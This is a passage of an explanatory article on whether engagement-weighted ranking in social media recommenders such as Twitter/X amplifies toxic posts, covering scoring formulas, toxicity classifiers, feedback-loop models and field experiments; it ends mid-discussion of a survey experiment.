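# How engagement-based training signals affect toxicity in content recommender systems

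## What is an engagement-trained recommender, and how is toxicity measured?

A recommender, or ranker, is the system that chooses which posts a social media user sees and in what order. Early feeds listed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The large platforms now rank posts mostly by using machine-learning models to predict how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each one. These recorded actions are called engagement, and the posts with the strongest predictions go to the top. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes critics' worry that choosing posts this way favours sensational and polarizing material.

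One concern is toxicity, meaning rude, insulting or hateful content. If toxic posts draw more reactions, a system that learns from reactions might show them more often and give the accounts that post them a larger audience. Whether this happens depends on the details of the ranking. The evidence for it also depends on how researchers decided which posts were toxic.

### One feed request, from start to finish

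In March 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) published large parts of its ranking code. No other very large platform had released as much, so Twitter's system is the best worked example.

When a user opens Twitter's main feed, For You, the software first gathers candidate posts. Twitter said it selected about 1,500 from hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user follows and half from accounts the user doesn't follow. For followed accounts, a model estimates how likely the user and each author are to interact, and the software includes more posts from authors with higher estimates. For other accounts, it selects posts based on what followed accounts and like-minded users have engaged with, and on how popular a post is within each of about 145,000 communities of interest. Past engagement therefore affects the feed before the candidates are ranked.

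The system next ranks the candidates. In the 2023 version, a neural network with about 48 million parameters used thousands of facts about the post, its author and the user to estimate the probability of each of ten actions the user might take. The software combined these probabilities into one score and sorted the candidates by it. Further rules then adjust the result. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these rules in the code that X released in 2025, which predicts 15 actions rather than ten. That version drops any post older than 48 hours, and it multiplies the score of a stranger's reply by 0.5625 unless X's engineers have changed the default. Finally, the software mixes in advertisements and account suggestions. Twitter said the whole process took under 1.5 seconds and ran about five billion times a day.

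The platform logs what the user does next. X's code repository includes a real-time stream of explicit user actions, such as likes and replies, and implicit ones, such as clicks and profile visits. Each post shown to a user can then serve as a training example that pairs the information available to the model at that moment with a record of whether the user replied, liked or scrolled past. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit these records. Twitter described its network as "continuously trained", which makes it a self-learning recommender, meaning that it learns from reactions to its own earlier selections.

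### The weighted sum

The step that turns many predictions into one score is short enough to write out:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is the number of points that action earns. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the main weights of the 2023 system as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet (Twitter's word for a share) and 0.5 for a like.

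Take two invented posts. In post A, a public library announces that it will open on Sundays. In post B, somebody calls everyone who cycles to work an idiot. Suppose the model makes the following predictions for one user:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
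| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.1375 | | 0.430 |

Post B scores about three times as high as post A, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like A and twice as likely to share it. B's lead comes entirely from the reply weight. With the other two weights unchanged, B outscores A whenever a reply is worth more than 1.8 points. The reply weight is also the same whatever the reply says, so a thank-you and an insult both count for 13.5.

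The trade publication Social Media Today lists more terms from the full formula: 75 points for a reply that the post's author then engages with, 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes, and 0.005 for watching half of a video. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", counted heavily against a post, and that users could improve their feeds by giving such feedback.

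A reply is worth 27 likes partly because replies are rare. According to Twitter's documentation, as reproduced on the third-party page *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Li and Gao explain the difference more favorably, suggesting that replies earn more because they take effort and are better evidence of a post's quality. They rightly separate the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be accurate or inaccurate, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment about what each action is worth. In August 2026, X cut the reply weight to 5.0, although post B would still score higher.

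In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Many readers took this to mean two to four times the reach, which Narayanan called completely incorrect because reach also depends on competing posts and on how users react over time.

### Features, targets and weights

Discussions of what a recommender "trains on" often run together three different things, and replies can play all three parts.

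The number of replies a post has already received is an input feature, which the model uses to make a prediction. Whether this particular user replies is a training target, the outcome the model learns to predict. The 13.5 is a weight, applied after the model has made its prediction. (Engineers also use "weights" to mean the learned parameters inside a neural network, which are different.) "Training signal" is an umbrella term for all three.

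A recommender can use engagement as a model input, as something the model predicts, and as a weighted term in the ranking score, and removing one of these uses does not necessarily remove the others. If a platform deletes the reply count from the model's inputs, the model will still learn to predict replies from the author's history or the wording of the post, and predicted replies will still raise the post's score. If the platform instead sets the reply weight to zero, posts gain nothing for being likely to provoke replies, but the reply count may still help the model predict likes and shares.

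Input features that count earlier engagement measure a post's popularity, and they can strongly influence recommendations. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, explained that for a brand-new post, Twitter's model had to rely on the author, the author's network and the text. As reactions came in, real-time engagement data came to dominate the other inputs. The reactions a post gets in its first few minutes therefore strongly affect who sees it later.

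Outsiders can see some of these parts better than others. Bekavac and Mayer found that an author's paid verification status is an input feature of X's ranking model, but they could not establish whether it raises or lowers a score, because the trained model is not public. The 2025 code also contained 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero. The real values were in a separate configuration, so the release showed which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. Even complete code would give a limited picture of how a recommender behaves without the data it was trained on. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns in user behaviour come from the data.

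### Four ways to label a post

To measure how toxic a feed is, researchers need a label for every post in it, often hundreds of thousands. They usually use a classifier, a model trained on comments that people have already labelled. Since 2017 the standard one has been the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers pick a threshold and count everything above it as toxic. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used Detoxify, an open-source alternative, with a threshold of 0.5.

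Sentiment models classify text as positive, neutral or negative. Negativity is broader and milder than toxicity. A complaint about a late train and a note of mourning are both negative, but neither is toxic, so a finding about one property does not necessarily apply to the other.

A third method is to write a definition and have a large language model apply it. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mark tweets as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict. One of the researchers labelled 200 tweets without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed fairly well with this one person's judgment, with an F1 score of 0.7. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were actually agitating with the share of agitating tweets that the model flagged; 1 is perfect.)

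Researchers can also ask users to rate what they see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds: what emotion the author expressed, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, how reading it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it. Users can see images and know context that a text model lacks, but their own politics may lead them to misread an author. Milli and colleagues therefore also put the questions about the tweets themselves to GPT-4, and got qualitatively similar results.

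These methods can disagree about the same post. Efstratiou and colleagues give the example "Politician X is trying to destroy America". They count it as agitating but not toxic, because it could rouse both X's supporters and opponents. It also attacks no one's identity. A toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score because it contains no insults or swear words, while a sentiment model would probably classify it as negative. A user who supports X might report hostility towards their own side, while an opponent might see a fair warning and ask for more posts like it. One study could therefore rate a feed full of such posts as civil and another could rate it as inflammatory, without either research team making a mistake.

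### What the classifiers get wrong

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and listed many errors in its scoring. The service scores each text in isolation, so banter between friends and abuse from a stranger get the same score if the words match. It misses hatred that relies on background knowledge, and it penalizes slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later work found that it disproportionately flags African-American English and rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold.

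A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of people would find the comment toxic, or that it is twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4. Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike any real feed. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving the versions numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number flagged. Two studies that used Perspective in different years may therefore have used different versions of the model.

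Detoxify has the advantage of a fixed public version, but its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic regardless of tone. The choice of model can noticeably change a finding. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how toxicity spreads through reply threads, found that a flagged comment multiplied the risk of a flagged reply by 3.44 under the standard Detoxify model and by 2.76 under a sister model.

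Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of toxicity. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), three researchers with years of experience in the field labelled posts using Perspective's definition. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on toxicity in one sample was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Classifier errors distort a comparison between two feeds less if they affect both equally, because a classifier that misses a third of the toxic posts in each feed still gets the ratio right. The comparison becomes less reliable when the feeds differ in dialect, language or subject. If a ranked feed contains more posts from sports fans who swear and fewer from news agencies, some of its measured toxicity will be swearing that isn't toxic.

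Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration and stopped accepting new access requests after February. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective-based study with the original tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use for comparison but not to score new posts.

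### Exposure, amplification and influence

An exposure is one appearance of one post in one user's feed. Morosini and colleagues count a post as soon as it loads during browsing, whether or not the user pauses on it. Amplification is the rise in exposure to some kind of content under a ranked feed compared with a baseline feed. Huszár and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, measured it with a long-running experiment in which Twitter had randomly assigned nearly two million daily users to a chronological feed. Morosini and colleagues adapt the idea to accounts that browse both kinds of feed:

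$$A = \left( \frac{r_{\text{ranked}}}{r_{\text{chronological}}} - 1 \right) \times 100\%$$

where $r$ is the average share of posts in each feed that have the property in question. If 3% of posts in the ranked feed are toxic and 2% in the chronological one, amplification is 50%. It is also one extra toxic post in every hundred. Both descriptions are correct, and they leave very different impressions, so it pays to look for the underlying shares whenever a study reports a large percentage.

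Concentration of influence is the degree to which a few accounts receive most of the exposure or shares. Efstratiou and colleagues count how many participants each account reached, add up the gaps between the most widely seen account's count and each of the others, and divide by the largest possible total. The result is 0 when every account reaches the same number of people and approaches 1 when a single account dominates. Since most accounts in a small sample reach only one or two people, the top account largely determines the result. The share of all views that goes to the top 1% of accounts would better reflect changes below the top account.

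### The trouble with the chronological baseline

Nearly all of these measurements compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed is an attractive baseline because it involves no predictions and some platforms offer it as a setting. Milli and colleagues could collect the first ten tweets of both feeds for the same user at the same moment. But the two feeds differ in more than ranking.

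Chronological and recommended feeds draw on different pools of posts. A chronological feed contains posts from followed accounts, while about half of the candidates for Twitter's recommended feed in 2023 came from accounts the user did not follow. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio therefore captures everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. If posts from accounts the user does not follow are more toxic on average than posts from followed accounts, the recommended feed could show amplification even if it ordered its candidates randomly.

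A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models this formally by giving each followed account attention strictly in proportion to its output. If a user follows ten accounts, and nine post once a day while the tenth posts 41 times, the tenth fills 82% of the feed. If that account is abusive, the baseline is already highly toxic, and a ranker that merely limits repeated authors will appear to reduce toxicity. The same ranker will appear to increase toxicity if the frequent poster is a news agency. Accounts with large followings also appear in more users' chronological feeds, so they have more exposure to lose when ranking starts, which is why Efstratiou and colleagues adjust for follower numbers.

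Comparing ranked and chronological feeds for the same user is meant to hold that user's choices constant, but the list of followed accounts records those choices only crudely. Someone may follow a columnist and want only the angriest columns. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranker that picks those columns could be exploiting an impulse or giving the reader what they would have chosen with finer controls. The chronological comparison cannot distinguish the two, so the researchers also asked people what they wanted to see. The list is also not entirely the user's own choice, since X's software includes a service that recommends accounts to follow.

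## How can a ranker favour toxic posts without being told to?

A slight difference in how users react to posts can lead a ranker to favour insults, even if nobody at the platform writes a rule that rewards them. Suppose users reply to 6 in every 100 negative posts they see and to 5 in every 100 equally interesting posts of other kinds. The platform logs these replies and trains the next version of the model on them. The model has no category called "negative", but its inputs include each post's wording and its author's history, and some combination of the two will predict the extra replies. The model then predicts a reply rate of about 6% for negative posts and 5% for the others, so the negative posts move up the feed. More people see them, so the next log contains more reactions to them.

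Retraining on a log with more negative posts doesn't necessarily increase their advantage, because the log also records more occasions when a user scrolled past one. If the users' habit hasn't changed, the reply rate is still 6 in 100, and a model that estimates rates correctly will learn the same small difference again. Negative posts then get a fixed advantage, which appears in full the first time the trained model ranks a feed. For the advantage to grow, something else has to change between rounds: a running count of past engagement, the users' tastes, or what authors choose to write.

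The example below uses negativity, but the same arithmetic applies to any property that raises predicted engagement. Whether toxicity raises it, and whether authors adapt to the rewards, are empirical questions.

### How a 20% edge becomes 45% of a feed

Suppose 20% of all posts are negative and the rest are ordinary. In both groups, relevance to the user is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ranker scores an ordinary post by its relevance and a negative post by its relevance times 1.2, the ratio of 6 replies to 5. The feed shows the highest-scoring fraction $f$ of posts.

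Showing the top fraction means setting a cutoff score $c$. An ordinary post clears it if its relevance is above $c$, which happens with probability $1-c$. A negative post only needs a relevance above $c/1.2$, so its probability is $1-c/1.2$. The two groups together must fill the feed:

$$0.8\,(1-c) + 0.2\left(1-\frac{c}{1.2}\right) = f \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1-f}{0.9667}$$

If the feed shows the top 10%, the cutoff is 0.931. About 22.4% of negative posts clear it, and 6.9% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, that puts 45 negative and 55 ordinary ones in a feed of 100. Negative posts are 45% of the feed and 20% of the pool, an overexposure of about 2.2. (When the pool is all the posts from accounts a user follows, this ratio is the user's algorithmic negativity bias.)

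If the feed shows the top half instead, the cutoff drops to 0.517, and 56.9% of negative posts and 48.3% of the others score above it. The feed of 500 then contains 114 negative posts, or 23%, an overexposure of about 1.1.

The ranker's preference is identical in the two cases. What differs is how many posts it turns away. With a low cutoff, most posts that get in would have done so anyway, and the bonus only matters for the few near the line. With a high cutoff, nearly every post that gets in is near the line. For this example the overexposure works out as

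$$\frac{\text{negative share of feed}}{\text{negative share of pool}} = 0.86 + \frac{0.14}{f}$$

down to $f = 1/30$, where the feed becomes entirely negative. Real feeds can be that selective: a user who reads the first 50 of Twitter's 1,500 or so candidates sees one in 30.

An entirely negative feed results partly from assuming that relevance cannot exceed 1, so that only negative posts can score between 1 and 1.2. If relevance instead follows an exponential distribution, in which a few posts are far more relevant than the rest, the same 20% bonus makes negative posts 22% of the top half, 27% of the top tenth and 31% of the top thirtieth. Selectivity still magnifies the bias, but much less. Inferring a feed's make-up from the size of the bonus therefore also requires knowing how widely the other parts of the score vary.

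### A second round, with past shares in the score

So far nothing carries over from one feed to the next, but adding a popularity measure changes that. In this example, a fifth of the authors write only negative posts, all authors post equally often, and each appearance of a post earns the same number of shares on average. From the second round on, the ranker multiplies each new post's score by $1 + ks$, where $s$ is the author's shares in the previous round divided by the average per author, and $k$ sets how much popularity counts.

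When the top 10% of posts are shown, a negative author has 2.24 times the average number of shares after the first round, and any other author has 0.69 times the average. With $k = 0.1$, the multipliers are 1.224 and 1.069, so popularity gives negative authors an extra advantage of about 15%. Combined with the 20% advantage for tone, the total is 37%, and negative posts fill 61% of the second feed. A negative author's exposure rises from a little over three times that of another author in the first round to more than six times in the second.

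The table shows the share of the feed that is negative over four rounds. In the last two rows, the ranker stops rewarding negativity after the first round, as if engineers had found and removed the bias.

| Ranker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone bonus, no popularity measure | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Tone bonus, popularity with $k = 0.1$ | 45% | 61% | 71% | 76% |
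| Tone bonus removed after round 1, $k = 0.1$ | 45% | 39% | 34% | 31% |
| Tone bonus removed after round 1, $k = 0.2$ | 45% | 52% | 60% | 68% |

The first row shows one-off selection, which has a large effect, but one that would be the same after a year as after a day. In the second row, negative authors' share of the feed grows and then levels off at about 82%. In the third, their old advantage fades slowly and the share falls back towards 20%. The last row is the most troubling, because the share keeps rising until negative authors fill the whole feed, even though the ranker no longer responds to tone. Only their earlier lead keeps them ahead. Popularity is also measured per author, not per post, so it would lift whatever these accounts posted next, even a recipe.

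Whether a small leftover advantage fades or grows depends on a simple product:

$$\frac{k}{1+k}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The advantage grows when the product is above 1. With a feed of the top 10%, the tipping point is $k = 1/8$, so the advantage fades at $k = 0.1$ and grows at $k = 0.2$. With a feed of the top half, the product is below 1 for every $k$, and the advantage always fades. Selectivity therefore affects both the size of the initial bias and whether popularity can sustain it. These numbers come from a toy model, but researchers have built a far more detailed version, calibrated on French political Twitter.

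### Rich-get-richer effects in experiments and models

In an experiment reported in *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019), people behaved as this part of the loop requires. The 786 online participants each saw a list of 20 buttons, each leading to a picture of a cat or a dog, and clicked on one. The cats started at the top. In half of the conditions the order never changed, and in the other half the most-clicked picture moved to the top. When only three of the 20 pictures were of dogs, those three drew 27% of the clicks under the fixed order and 71% under the popularity order.

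This happens because dog lovers scroll down to find the dogs. With only three dog pictures, their clicks pile up on those few and push them to the top, where people without a preference click on them too. When there were seventeen dog pictures, dog lovers' clicks were spread over more of them, and the dogs drew only 53% under the popularity order. The percentages are rough, with about 100 people per condition, and more than half of all the participants called themselves dog people. But taste can't account for the gap between 27% and 71%, since dog people made up 50% of the first group and 55% of the second.

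Germano and colleagues also prove a version of this "few-get-richer" effect. They assume that a post is $\beta$ times as likely to get a click as the one just below it, and that most users have no preference between the two classes. A class then attracts more traffic when it is small than when it is large, provided that the small class has fewer than $M/(1+\beta)$ of the $M$ items. With the $\beta$ of 1.22 that they estimated from the clicks, the small class can have up to nine items out of 20. The result fits a rare type of post with a devoted audience, and some toxic content may be of this type. They conclude that moderators who remove some of the outlets that a committed minority seeks out could increase the total traffic to the rest.

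In the cat and dog experiment, every click counted the same. Social media rankers give extra credit for likes, shares and replies, which come disproportionately from certain people. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a ranker that gives an item 1 point for a click and $1+\eta$ points for a click followed by a like or share. If $\mu$ is the probability of such a reaction, an item's popularity is roughly proportional to $1 + \eta\mu$. Suppose that 10% of clicks on moderate articles lead to a like or share, and 20% of clicks on extreme ones. When only clicks count, the two kinds are equally popular. At $\eta = 100$, the ratio of their popularity is roughly 11 to 21. Extreme articles therefore rank higher for everybody, including people who would never share them. The paper proves that a higher $\eta$ increases both engagement and misinformation, which it measures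 as the distance between what people read and the truth. The proof assumes that people with extreme views like and share more.

D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied a closely related model with human participants. They first had 432 Americans choose among ten articles about the same news event, shown in random order, and say whether they would like or share the one they picked. From this they measured how strongly people favour top positions and like-minded articles, and how readily each political group reacts. They then simulated rankings with $\eta$ at 0 and at 100, and ran live rankings that changed with each new participant's choices. They conclude that rewarding active engagement and personalizing the rankings drive people towards more extreme and more polarized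 reading. However, they measured the political position of the news outlet, and an article from a far-left or far-right outlet can be polite. The result applies to toxicity only if toxic posts also get their reactions from an unusually active minority.

A popularity measure can also have the opposite effect. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users whose opinions shift towards the content they watch. The recommender combined each user's own history with what was popular among everyone. In one run, an almost neutral piece of content went viral, and the users' opinions gathered around it. When the recommender relied more heavily on the highest-scoring items, nothing went viral, each user kept seeing one-sided content, and opinions became more extreme. Davidson and Ye found that giving weight to virality could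 reduce polarization. Popularity measures extend the lead of whatever is ahead early on, and in their model that could be bland content, because moderate users could like it as readily as anyone else.

### Does concentration keep growing?

Most recommenders retrain regularly, and simulations can follow the effects for longer than outsiders can usually observe a platform. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening, then simulated two years in which eight kinds of recommender retrained every month on the choices they had influenced. The researchers varied the adoption rate, which is how often users chose from the recommendations rather than on their own.

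In the Amazon data, concentration generally rose with the adoption rate. It rose most steeply with a model called SpectralCF, where the Gini coefficient of purchases across products (0 if all sell equally, close to 1 if a few products make up nearly all sales) was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. In the Last.fm data, the same models changed concentration only mildly. In both datasets, the increase slowed over time and appeared to approach a ceiling, much like the second row of the table above.

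The study also shows how a comparison between systems can be mistaken for a change over time. At the end of the two years, simulated users who relied more on recommendations had mostly spread their choices more evenly than those who relied on them less. The group's earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had reported this as the loop broadening individual consumption. When the researchers followed each simulation month by month, they found that every group's choices had narrowed, but the heavy users of recommendations had started from a more varied position. The narrowing occurred at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, so some of it must come from the way they modelled unaided choice, which favours things a user has bought before.

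None of these products or songs has a tone, so we can't learn from the simulations whether toxic accounts would gain attention. But the simulations show that retraining can concentrate attention even when the content isn't malicious, and that the degree of concentration depends heavily on the model and the market.

### When users' tastes change too

The loop is stronger if seeing angry posts makes people like angry posts more. The reply rate itself then rises from one round to the next, and even a perfectly accurate model will keep raising its predictions. Researchers call this preference amplification. Several papers prove theorems about it, but their results differ because they assume different things about how people respond.

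Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask when a user's interest in something drifts without limit. In their simplest case, interest $\mu$ changes each time the user sees an item:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

(This $k$ describes the user and is unrelated to the popularity factor above.) If $k$ is positive, each exposure reinforces the user's current leaning, and interest diverges exponentially in one direction or the other. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, as for a user who gets bored, interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. The paper's more general theorem assumes little more than that high interest has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further. Under that assumption, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually stray arbitrarily far from where it began.

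In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, while real recommenders use one liked video to predict that the user will like similar ones. They analysed a standard recommender that represents each user and item as a list of numbers and scores each pairing by how well the lists match. They assumed that users drift slightly towards items that score well for them and away from those that score badly. They proved that, if the items are varied enough, only a user with no preferences at all stays unchanged, and any initial leaning gets stronger at every step. They left the speed of this change as an open problem.

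Their simulations used 100,000 items, of which 1% were "problematic", and a user with some initial taste for them. The probability of recommending a problematic item kept rising, even when they cut the share of such items to 0.1%, because similar but acceptable items served as a bridge. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) proves, for a related model, that repeatedly showing somebody one item draws their preferences to it if they were slightly favourable at the start, and to its exact opposite if they were slightly averse. A feed that keeps showing quarrels to people who dislike them could therefore put them off for good.

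*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) uses another set of assumptions and reaches a less alarming conclusion. In its model, the algorithm's estimate of the user and the user's actual preferences converge, and if they start close enough to an equilibrium, they stay near it. Mathematics alone therefore can't show whether feedback loops escalate. That depends on whether exposure to hostile posts increases people's appetite for them, reduces it or has no effect, which may differ from user to user.

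### What slows or stops the loop

Random exploration means filling some places in the feed without regard to the scores. In the worked example, filling a tenth of the places at random only dilutes the bias, lowering the negative share of the first feed from 45% to 42%. Exploration does more against the popularity loop, because it gives every author some shares, but about a third of the feed would have to be random to stop the growth in the last row of the table. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that chose at random changed users' interests much more slowly than any that learned. But adding a little noise to a recommender that had perfect information about the user's interests sped up the change, because the noise helped it find the items to which the user was most susceptible.

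In the same simulations, a steadily growing pool of items could also halt the drift for recommenders that explored enough, because no single item appeared often. The millions of new posts on social media each day may not have the same effect, because the theory also applies to categories of items. Angry posts as a category, and the accounts that write them, persist even though each post disappears within days.

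"Show less" buttons act directly on the score. In the worked example, a penalty of one-sixth on negative posts would cancel the bonus, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. A predicted click on "not interested" can supply such a penalty if enough users click it for the model to learn from and its weight is large enough. In the closest field test, Facebook applied the penalty itself, multiplying the scores of videos with borderline nudity by 0.1 for three weeks for 37,000 users who had been seeing a lot of them. Kalimeris and colleagues report that these users saw progressively fewer such videos than an equally large control group, and that their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The ranker had evidently been showing them more of these videos than was best even for engagement. Borderline nudity isn't toxicity, though, and the trial covered only people with unusually high exposure.

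If hostile feeds drive users away, a platform that trains on return visits will learn to avoid such feeds. A platform that trains only on reactions within a session gets no signal from users who have left. The users who remain are the ones who tolerate or enjoy the hostility, so their logs make it look more popular than before. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few formal treatments of users who can decline recommendations and find something elsewhere. In its model, all the harmful content is off the platform. The paper proves that if tastes are fixed, a recommender with a penalty for harm behaves exactly like one that only maximizes clicks, because keeping users clicking keeps them away from harm. This equivalence no longer holds once recommendations can change tastes. The theorem gives little reassurance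 about toxic feeds, where the harmful material is among the posts the platform can recommend.

Finally, other features can outweigh tone. If a ranker gives much more weight to whether a post comes from a close friend or concerns the user's own town, a 20% bonus for tone affects the ranking less, as in the calculation with long-tailed relevance. Some features may also happen to lower the scores of negative posts. If the user rarely interacts with the accounts that post them, a lower relationship score can outweigh the gain from tone, and the ranked feed may end up milder than the pool it came from.

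## Does toxic content draw more engagement, and do people then post more of it?

The feedback loop requires people to react more to toxic posts than to comparable civil ones, since otherwise a ranker would not learn to promote toxic posts. It also requires people to write more toxic posts after reading them or getting likes for them. If only the first condition holds, toxic posts move up the feed but their supply stays the same. Researchers have tested both conditions in field experiments, and the results conflict.

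### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether toxic content draws more engagement, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension on their desktop computers. The recruitment materials never mentioned toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random. The next item in the feed moved up to fill the gap, typically in less than half a second.

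The extension scored each English text with Detoxify and hid everything above 0.3. The researchers take this score to mean that three in ten human raters would call the text toxic, so the threshold is low. The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. The platforms' servers could not detect the hiding and kept sending treated users posts as toxic as those sent to the control group. The extension did not work on phones. Counting phone use, it hid about 4.4% of what treated users would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

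The table shows changes per user per day, with percentages relative to the average. "Offered" counts include content the extension hid, so hiding alone cannot lower them.

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Separate visits | no clear change | −1.4 (−24%) | −0.9 (−22%) |
| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (−23%) | no clear change | no clear change |
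| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | not measured |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%)* | not measured |
| Likes, posts and shares | −0.5 (−10%)* | no clear change | +0.2 (+36%)* |

*Weak evidence: significant only at the 10% level.

Most of the clear declines are in unobserved activities such as scrolling, opening comments and returning for another visit. Likes, posts and shares, which other users can see, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may be willing to read hostile material without wanting to endorse it publicly. A ranking formula that rewards viewing time or opened conversations would therefore tend to favour toxic posts more than one that rewards likes. The experiment provides less evidence about replies, which had by far the largest of the main weights in Twitter's 2023 formula, because its measure of public activity combines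 them with likes and shares.

On Twitter, the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 5% in likes, posts and shares. It doesn't exclude a fall of nearly 10% in active time, which would be as large as the one on Facebook. The results are also harder to interpret because treated users posted and reposted much less in Twitter's mobile app, where the extension hid nothing, though the mobile data cover only some days.

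The overall effect was modest. An index combining all engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and a narrower, prespecified index fell by 0.032. The first result was significant only at the 10% level once the researchers accounted for similarity between the same person's days, although the Facebook result was more robust. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and kept its main conclusions.

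The experiment can't entirely rule out that hiding any 7% of a feed would have had the same effect, because it had no group for whom the extension hid random posts. The researchers did check whether they had accidentally removed politics from the feeds. They had a language model sort the posts into 26 topics, and the mix of topics barely changed.

People shifted some of the time they saved to other sites. Use of 38 other social networks and messaging services, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, or 22%, mostly on social media sites such as Reddit. Time on the three treated platforms fell by about 2.3 minutes in total, if the uncertain Twitter estimate is included. A platform that reduces toxic content alone may therefore lose users' time to its competitors. If all platforms did so, users would have fewer alternatives, and each platform might lose less.

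### Do people click because they are curious?

The browser experiment compared whole feeds, whereas a ranker compares individual posts, so the experiment could miss toxic posts drawing more engagement than others in the same feed. For example, someone who likes ten posts a day regardless of what is in the feed will still like ten after the toxic posts are removed, even if those posts used to get more than their share of the likes.

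Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to comparing posts in a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Participants copied out a post, which ensured they read it. Some saw a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, and others saw the same sentence about Mondays. A third group saw an insult containing a swear word, and a fourth saw "You are very misguided." A link under each post opened three comments, which were the same for the toxic and non-toxic versions. Participants earned nothing by opening them.

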